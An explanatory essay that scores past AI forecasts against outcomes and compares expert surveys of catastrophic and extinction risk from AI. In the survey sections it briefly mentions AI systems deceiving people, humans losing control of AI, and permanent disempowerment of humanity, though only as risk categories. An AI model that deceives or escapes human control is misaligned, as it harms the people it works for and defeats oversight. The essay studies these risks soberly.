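We can check old forecasts against what happened instead of taking anyone's word for their accuracy. The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were far too optimistic, but several recent forecasts about particular AI abilities were too pessimistic.

### The forecasts of the 1960s

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) gives the usual date for the quote, 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original texts and dates it to 1960. Simon's deadline was either 1980 or 1985, and in both years machines could do very little of the work people did for a living.

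In the same passage, Simon predicted that people would keep many jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment, because of comparative advantage. People would specialize in the work where the machines' lead was smallest, even if machines could do it too. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The context weakens the claim, since a machine that can do a job may still do it worse than a person or cost more. But Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do, regardless of who ended up doing the work.

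Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016, but he had said only that it might happen. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The problem was still not substantially solved in the 1990s, a generation later.

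Minsky may never have made his most famous forecast. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers complained that the reporter had invented quotations. The article also misnames Alan Turing as "Ronald", so it is poor evidence of what Minsky believed.

The mathematician I. J. Good, an early writer on the idea of an intelligence explosion, guessed in 1962 that one would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years.

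These men were not typical of their colleagues. Only 27% of the computer scientists in Michie's 1972 poll expected human-level machines within twenty years. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers don't discuss timing at all, perhaps because researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it. By the mid-1970s most researchers had become cautious. Muehlhauser thinks the next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

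Some critics doubted the optimists at the time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the methods of the day would not lead to general intelligence, and Muehlhauser finds his criticisms largely correct. Dreyfus also wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess, which was fair to say of the programs he knew, but later ones played far better. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and a computer beat the champion in 1997, thirty years after his deadline.

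### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this against a collection of 257 published predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 predicted when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the author gave a range, and the year by which human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving if the author gave probabilities.

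The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than amateurs at predicting AI and that current predictions looked just like the failed ones. They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and found no support for it.

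Armstrong and Sotala agree that their comparison between experts and amateurs rests on an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for how each person had arrived at the prediction, which included the option "expert authority". An AI researcher who gave reasons could therefore count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups.

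Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by what people actually did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts no longer look alike. Armstrong still sees a preference for forecasts of 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, but it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers than among people working on AGI. He also calls the data "incredibly sparse".

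The match with failed predictions is also weak evidence. A prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years away, so failed predictions will always look short.

The collection is also a poor sample of expert opinion. AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. Muehlhauser says about 70% of those came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or people one writer interviewed in 2011 and 2012. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, surveys of similar people gave dates roughly ten years later than these public predictions. People who volunteer a prediction seem to expect AI sooner than people who answer surveys.

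The four AI Impacts surveys don't fit the joke either, because their HLMI dates kept getting closer. The latest date is 18 years away, which is within the range Armstrong and Sotala found popular, but that doesn't make it wrong.

### Scoring the AI Impacts milestones

Besides HLMI, the AI Impacts surveys ask about individual tasks, many of which researchers expected machines to master within ten years. These forecasts are much easier to check. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander compared the median forecasts from 2016 and 2022 with what AI had done by 2023. Judges helped him decide the doubtful cases. The table gives six of the tasks in his wording, slightly shortened.

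| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Result by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2025 | done in 2023 |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | done in 2019 |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | done in 2021 |
| Beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | not done |
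| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | not done |
| Beat the best Go players after training on about 50,000 games | 2024 | 2032 | not done |

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted that it would take eight years for a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as a top human player has played, roughly 50,000 in a lifetime. People often misread this as a forecast of when a machine would first beat a champion, which AlphaGo had already done by defeating Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey began. AlphaGo had trained on millions of games, so its win didn't meet the survey's condition, which tests how efficiently a machine learns. The condition is easy to overlook in Grace and colleagues' 2023 results, which shorten it to "after same # games".

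By Alexander's scoring, the 2016 forecasts did well. Six tasks came earlier than the median forecast and six came later or were overdue, so the researchers were not generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Angry Birds* was the only task that fell outside their 90% confidence range.

Alexander's favorable result depends partly on which average he used. For the history essay, he used the median answer, 2023, which he calls exactly right. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* averages the respondents' probability curves instead and gives 2026 for the same task, three years too late.

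A task may also be feasible even though no machine has done it, and AI Impacts asks what a leading laboratory could build, not what it has built. Few leading laboratories have much reason to spend a year on *Angry Birds*, so the researchers may have been right about what was possible and wrong only about what anyone would bother to do. That explanation is less convincing for laundry, since a robot that folded clothes as well as the best humans would be worth a lot of money.

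The 2022 forecasts look much worse. By 2023 machines had done nine of the tasks, all earlier than the median forecast. Researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. Machines had already mastered poker, simple Python coding and one image-sorting task when the survey went out, but the median forecasts still put all three several years in the future. ChatGPT did another five about three months after the survey closed, though researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

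But a score of nine to nothing exaggerates the error, because a year after a survey, the only forecasts anyone can check are for tasks that arrived early. If a respondent predicted 2027 for a task that takes until 2035, nobody can see the mistake until 2027. Alexander's scoring of the 2022 survey would have leaned toward "too pessimistic" even if the researchers' errors had been evenly balanced.

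Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, such as six for a task that seems hard but not very hard. If so, their forecast dates should have been six years later when AI Impacts repeated the survey after six years. If they had firm dates in mind, the dates shouldn't have moved at all. The median change between 2016 and 2022 was three years, halfway between the two. Guessing this way could make the same people seem accurate in 2016 and inaccurate in 2022 without any change in their skill.

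The researchers were also bad at predicting which tasks AI would be able to do first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected in 2022 and the actual order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

### Mathematics

Mathematics is the clearest case of researchers misjudging the order in which AI would become able to do different tasks. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2046 but to prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals only by 2066. In 2022 the median forecasts were 2032 and 2037. The 2023 respondents again expected the bestseller first, and proving the theorems was one of the few tasks they expected to take more than ten years.

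Researchers expected machines to learn advanced mathematics late, perhaps because many people think of it as the height of human intelligence. But its answers are right or wrong, so a model can attempt millions of problems and learn from the ones it gets right. This is harder with fiction, because nobody can automatically check whether a chapter is good.

The first big surprise came in July 2025, when AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high school students. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

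Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that level in 2025. The contest's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI asked three former medalists to grade its answers.

The result makes one of the 2016 forecasts look much too late. The median respondent that year expected AI to take until 2051 to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a similar contest for university students. By 2022 the median forecast had moved to 2027.

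Theorems for journals are harder to grade than contest problems, because a research problem has no known solution to compare a proof against. Either other mathematicians read the proof, which can take months, or someone writes it in a formal language so that a computer can check each step. Even after a computer check, a person has to confirm that the formal version matches the intended theorem and that the theorem is new and important enough for a top journal. The forecasts of 2037 and 2066 should be scored only against results that have passed such checks, not against a company's announcement that its model has proved something.

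The bestseller forecast is even harder to score, because success depends on what people buy as well as on how well a machine writes. A novelist who used AI also has good reasons not to disclose it.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's results

The Olympiad question was part of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts. By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 were about AI performance on the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

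| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress in all four cases, and the superforecasters were further off. These errors are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones, because they all depended on how fast language models would improve. Anyone who misjudged that would probably get all four wrong.

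The forecasters expected much faster progress in clean energy than the world achieved, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. For example, the median superforecaster thought machines would capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert thought 0.60 million. The real figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than members of the public. But the typical individual forecaster did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Combining everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, though the combined forecast did not clearly beat the rule that extended the trend.

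The institute's current panel, LEAP, may be making a similar mistake. In April and May 2026, it forecast results on a measure from METR, which tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports.

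We can work out how fast the experts expected the measure to grow. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, and 8.4 months were left in the year:

8.4 months / 1.2 doublings = 7 months per doubling

Seven months is roughly the older trend. At the faster rate seen since 2024, one doubling about every three months, the 80% measure would reach about ten hours by the end of the year:

1.5 hours × 2^(8.4 / 3) ≈ 10 hours

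The experts were in effect predicting that progress would slow to its earlier pace. It still could, since a single new model can bring several months' progress at once. But the institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### From short forecasts to long ones

The experts' past errors are a poor guide to correcting their date for HLMI, because the errors go in both directions. Simon and Minsky expected progress too soon, but adding decades to every forecast to compensate would have been badly wrong for the Olympiad, where success came earlier than forecast. Moving every date earlier because of the Olympiad would have been wrong for laundry.

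Old forecasts that looked decades ahead would be better evidence, but few can be scored. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined such forecasts and found that they were often too vague to judge. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the short-range questions and how likely they thought the various long-term disasters were, so we can't use short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range views to trust.

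Recent surprises are still some reason to expect HLMI sooner. If researchers keep underestimating how fast AI improves, their longer-range forecasts probably contain some of the same error. The size of that error depends on what kind of progress HLMI still requires. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only work and money, which people predict fairly well, from progress that needs new ideas, which people can hardly predict at all. Extending a trend makes sense for the first kind, but researchers disagree about which kind HLMI requires.

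Success on benchmarks also differs from HLMI in kind. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and companies can train their models for it, sometimes on the very questions it contains. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because the best models score close to the maximum. HLMI covers every task, including physical ones, so its date is the date of the last task:

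T(HLMI) = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

where each *T* is the year in which machines can do one particular task better and more cheaply than people. Suppose there were only four tasks, with dates of 2027, 2030, 2034 and 2060. If machines managed the first three five years early, every news report would be about how badly experts had underestimated AI, and HLMI would still arrive in 2060.

Forecasting HLMI well therefore requires knowing which tasks will take longest to automate, and researchers have been bad at predicting this. Many expected mathematical jobs to be among the last automated, which looks doubtful given the progress in mathematics since then. If the tasks they thought were hardest turn out to be easier, HLMI could come much sooner than they expect. But a task they thought was easy, such as folding laundry, may be what delays it.

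The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. That question will test a forecast made only eight years ahead, less than half the time between the latest AI Impacts survey and its forecast date for HLMI.

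## How likely do experts think very good and very bad outcomes are?

AI Impacts asks separately how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be for humanity. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five outcomes. In 2023, 2,704 people answered.

| Long-run effect of HLMI | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as people flourishing far more than today | 23% | 10% |
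| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The means add to 100% because each person's answers do. The medians add to only 75%, since the middle answer in each row can come from a different person. Only the means therefore show how the group divided its probability.

On average, respondents gave 32% to the two extremes combined and 68% to the three middle categories. Researchers who expected either a very good future or a catastrophic one, with nothing in between, would have put nearly all their probability on the extremes. The same averages could arise if a third of respondents were certain of an extreme outcome and the rest were certain of a middling one. But 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremes, according to Grace and colleagues, and the typical respondent thought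 neither was likely.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 = 0.33) could therefore be described both as optimists about AI and as researchers who see a serious risk of catastrophe. Similarly, 59% of pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Senior and junior researchers gave similar answers.

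The median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was still 10% in 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three years. Its mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, even though the forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier over those fourteen months.

### Asking directly about extinction

AI Impacts also asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without telling people to assume that HLMI will exist. Each respondent gets one of three wordings at random. The results below are from 2023.

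| Cause in the question | Deadline | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | none | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | none | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The answers to the control question are too high to fit with the others. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which advances in AI could lead to disaster, so

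P(disaster through loss of control) ≤ P(disaster through AI advances)

Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a mean of 19.4%, compared with 16.2% for those asked about AI advances in general. Chance differences between the groups may explain some of this. Naming a cause may also make a disaster easier to picture, and so seem more likely.

Respondents to the five-category question gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of only 9%, which is similarly puzzling. That category includes extinction, so its mean should be at least about as high as those for extinction and disempowerment in the direct questions. It may be lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, whereas they gave a single probability in each direct question. Some may also have counted disempowerment as only "on balance bad".

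In the December 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10% and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio. A small shift in answers was enough to double the median. Because round answers are common, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of the group answers 10% or more. Across all three wordings, the share answering 10% or more rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024. In the 2024 survey, 26% answered at least 25%.

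Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the 2024 answers put the chance of something like extinction at 1% or less, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. The answers are much too spread out to call 10% the expert consensus. But about three quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more, which most people would consider alarming in any other technology, so Hanania goes slightly too far when he concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

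The answers also don't translate directly into a view on what to do. Asked which pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster pace than today's and 34% chose a slower one. Opinion may have changed since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, though the question was different.

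The question covers more than extinction, though news reports often shorten the result to a chance that AI will "wipe out humanity". It also includes permanent disempowerment, in which billions of people could still be alive but have no say over their future. Grace acknowledges in the AI Impacts FAQ that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and other disasters. She sees some evidence that extinction got only a small part of it, since several people wrote comments about other outcomes.

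### Earlier and smaller surveys of researchers

Researchers already disagreed in 1972, when Michie asked the computer scientists in his poll about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. According to Müller and Bostrom, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few called it "overwhelming".

The claim that experts see a one-in-three chance of a bad result comes from Müller and Bostrom's survey. The figure is 31%, the sum of the mean probabilities of 13% for "on balance bad" and 18% for "extremely bad", which their form explained as an existential catastrophe. The same two categories add up to 27% in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Much of the difference between "one in three" and "5%" comes from counting one category or two, and from using a mean or a median.

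The four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed saw the future quite differently.

| Group | Extremely good | Middle three categories | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 28% | 49% | 24% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 17% | 64% | 18% |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 31% | 63% | 6% |
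| Most-cited AI authors | 20% | 72% | 8% |

The AGI group put about half of its probability on the two extremes, while the most-cited authors put 28% there. The groups are small, with only 29 answers from the most-cited authors, but the idea that the future could turn out either wonderful or terrible seems to have been most common among people already committed to building general intelligence. The AGI group also made up 72 of the 170 respondents, so it strongly influenced the overall 31%.

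Baobao Zhang and colleagues put the five-category question to machine-learning researchers in 2019 and got 373 answers. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 2%, the lowest in any of these surveys, and the median for an extremely good one was 20%. *Forecasting AI Progress* also turns the answers into a single score, on which "on balance good" counts as 1 and "neutral" as 0. The result was 0.59, or mildly good. If the extremes count as 2 and −2, the 2023 AI Impacts means give

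(2 × 0.23) + (1 × 0.29) + (0 × 0.21) − (1 × 0.18) − (2 × 0.09) = 0.39

which is also on the good side. But a score like this treats human extinction as only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance, and it lets a chance of extinction cancel out against an equal chance of flourishing. Many people would refuse that bargain, so a positive score doesn't show that researchers think the gamble is worth taking.

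Some surveys ask whether respondents agree with a statement or feel optimistic, rather than asking for a probability. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences agreed that it was plausible for decisions by AI systems to cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This figure doesn't measure how likely they thought such a catastrophe was, because two people who both put the chance at 1% could disagree about whether that counts as plausible. Among 216 computer science professors polled in 2023, 72% were optimistic about where we will end up with AI, and 17% were pessimistic. Portfolio also cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults.

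### Forecasters and risk specialists

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and the median AI expert said 3%. Experts on nuclear and biological risks gave 2%, and 15 specialists in threats to human survival gave 4.75%. Grace and colleagues say that because there were so few AI experts, the margin of error on their 3% runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

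The superforecasters had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve, which is one reason not to treat their 0.38% estimate as the most reliable. But they could still be right that extinction is very hard to bring about, since people live nearly everywhere and would try to stop it.

Leaders in AI safety gave much higher estimates in February 2026. The same 59 summit attendees who expected AGI around 2033 gave a median chance of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Selection probably explains much of the difference, as it does the group's early dates, though its members have thought about the question far longer than most.

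In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about a different kind of disaster. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start, which today would mean over 800 million people. Panelists answered for one scenario in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

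| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians, and neither row is a forecast of what will happen. For that, one needs the chance of each world. The average LEAP expert had earlier expected 23% of panelists to call progress by 2030 rapid, which can serve as a crude stand-in for the chance of the rapid world. If every slower world carried a risk of only 2% by 2100, the overall risk would be

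(0.23 × 10%) + (0.77 × 2%) = 3.8%

The true overall figure is presumably higher, because progress could also fall between slow and rapid. The calculation is rough, since it mixes an average with medians.

The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70%. So a person can think a major AI accident is more likely than not while also thinking the death of a tenth of humanity is very unlikely.

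### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest figures for the near future. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk, each estimating severity only for risks within their expertise. They estimated that 18 of the 24 each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organizations and governments take no further measures against AI risks.

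The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons. The figure was 21.0% for deliberate use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18.0% for the concentration of power and wealth. With what the study calls pragmatic mitigations, meaning affordable efforts to reduce the risks, the first two fell to 12% each and the third to 11%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

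"Catastrophe" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. A very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify. In the forecasting tournament, where a catastrophe had to kill around 800 million people, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues say this difference in definitions is one reason the two sets of figures are hard to compare.

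The 18 figures also can't be added up. Eighteen chances of 10% would make 180%, which is impossible. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.90¹⁸ = 85%

but they aren't. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between companies would raise several risks at once. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be no higher than the largest single figure, 21.5%. The experts never estimated the combined chance, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading a high one into their results.

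### Numbers from individuals

In September 2026 several AI researchers gave personal estimates that spread quickly through the press. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The article's summary has "this decade" instead of "within the next decade", which would shorten the period from about ten years to about four.

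IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and gave no deadline. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

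Irving gave his estimate in a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The interviews show that some people who know the technology well hold such views, but not how common those views are.

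### Why an average would mean nothing

It is tempting to collect all these percentages and take the middle. The table shows what would go into such an average.

| Who answered | What they judged | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | extinction or similar disempowerment | none | median 10% |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups, 2012–2013 | bad or extremely bad effect, if HLMI exists | none | mean 31% |
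| Machine-learning researchers, 2019 | extremely bad effect, if HLMI exists | none | median 2% |
| Language researchers, 2022 | whether a catastrophe like nuclear war is plausible | this century | 36% agreed |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | extinction | 2100 | median 3% |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | median 25% |
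| LEAP experts, 2026 | over 10% of people die, if progress is slow or rapid | 2100 | medians 2% and 10% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | mean 21.5% |

The Delphi experts' 21.5% is for an event that causes $100 billion in losses, while the superforecasters' 0.38% is for human extinction. Both groups could be right, because nearly every event that causes such losses leaves humanity alive. Combining the two figures would therefore not give the probability of any event.

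Deadlines matter as much as definitions. Suppose the chance of extinction really were 10% per decade and stayed at that level. By 2100, 7.4 decades from now, it would have grown to

1 − 0.90^7.4 = 54%

Hinton's estimate of 10% within a decade may be far more pessimistic than the 10% that AI Impacts' median respondent gave with no deadline. The difference would be smaller if the risk fell sharply after that decade, which could happen if people learned to control the machines.

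Groups' estimates can be compared only if the groups answered nearly the same question. The superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament did, so the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% reflects a real difference of opinion. The safety leaders' question was close to AI Impacts' question about the next 100 years. Published researchers gave a median of 5% on the AI Impacts question in 2023, and the safety leaders gave 25% on theirs three years later.

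The audience at a public event at Harvard gave even higher estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports their answers to an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. Most of that gap probably comes from who attended, since these people had come to hear about the subject. But the organizers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to tick instead of an empty box, and AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

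### Do the questions themselves inflate the risk?

Some AI researchers think that asking people about extinction makes them worry about it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questionnaire and declined to answer it. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions are written from the point of view of an "AI-doomer" and that some require people to assume HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions don't specify how AI would kill everyone, what it could do or when. Critics also note that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that considers AI one of the main threats to humanity's survival.

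Grace told Scientific American that there should be at least one survey of whether researchers take the danger seriously, and that she has written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will cause extinction. She notes in the FAQ that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

Dietterich's objection to the HLMI assumption applies only to the five-category question. The direct questions about extinction don't include that assumption, and their means were higher, so it can't have inflated them. The five-category question also presents "extremely good" and "extremely bad" in the same way, and respondents gave "extremely good" more than twice the probability. Van Erven is right that the scenarios are vague, but a more specific question might not produce lower numbers, since the only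 one of the three wordings that names a mechanism, loss of control, got the highest answers.

The most serious evidence against the numbers comes from an experiment with members of the public, run alongside the 2022 tournament. Some participants first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Their estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those given as percentages. A drop of that size would turn an answer of 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

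Grace doubts that people who write "5%" really mean something tiny. She argues that someone who believed the chance was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also wrote 10%, 25% or 50%, and it's hard to see how all of those could stand for a tiny chance. To her knowledge, nobody has repeated the experiment, and even if the effect is real, the low answers may be no more accurate than the high ones. Finally, if reflection led people to the low numbers, those who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines should give lower estimates than the rest, but in her survey they gave similar or slightly higher ones.

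This is a good answer to the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and round it up, but it is less convincing if they have no number in mind. They may then write something like 5 or 10 when given a box for a percentage, and something like one in a million when given a lightning strike as a comparison, without having believed either beforehand. People who have thought hard about the subject are only a partial check, since many of them presumably did so because it worried them.

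Dietterich doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis before they answer, and he wants funding for research that assesses each risk and benefit properly. Grace also wants more analysis, so they disagree mainly about whether publishing a rough number helps in the meantime. Her best argument is that thousands of answers disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, even if each answer is a poor measure of the risk.

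## Where does the picture of two paths come from, and how do audiences respond to it?

Many popular accounts of advanced AI describe a future that is either wonderful or catastrophic. They leave out the outcomes in between, to which researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave 68% of their probability. The two-path picture comes from a few widely read texts, the oldest of which appeared seven years before Michie's poll. Depending on the text, the paths can be conditions in which humanity might end up, courses of action it might take, or rival predictions of what AI will do.

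### Good's "last invention"

I. J. Good published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965, though some copies give the year as 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn improve on itself. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

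He added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is a demanding condition, because people would be relying on the machine itself to explain how to control it. His sentence covers the path on which the machine is docile and people no longer need to invent anything, but not what happens otherwise.

Good wanted the machine built, and his paper begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He thought the danger lay in not having one soon enough, which is nearly the opposite of what worries most people who quote him today.

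People who quote Good often drop his condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation with a full stop after "need ever make". Rudolf and Florence's *Positive visions for AI* also summarizes his remark without the condition. Tim Urban's 2015 Wait But Why essay changes the verb as well, calling superintelligence "the last invention we'll ever make", whereas Good wrote about what people would *need* to invent. Urban's wording fits both paths, because people would also stop inventing if they went extinct.

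### Hawking's "best or worst thing"

The best-known wording of the two-path picture comes from a 2014 article in the *Independent* by the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists (Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek). They wrote that humanity was facing "potentially the best or worst thing" in its history, and complained that very few people were studying the risks.

By 2016 he had dropped the word "potentially". In a speech published as *LCFI Launch*, given in Cambridge at the opening of a research center on the future of intelligence, he said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which.

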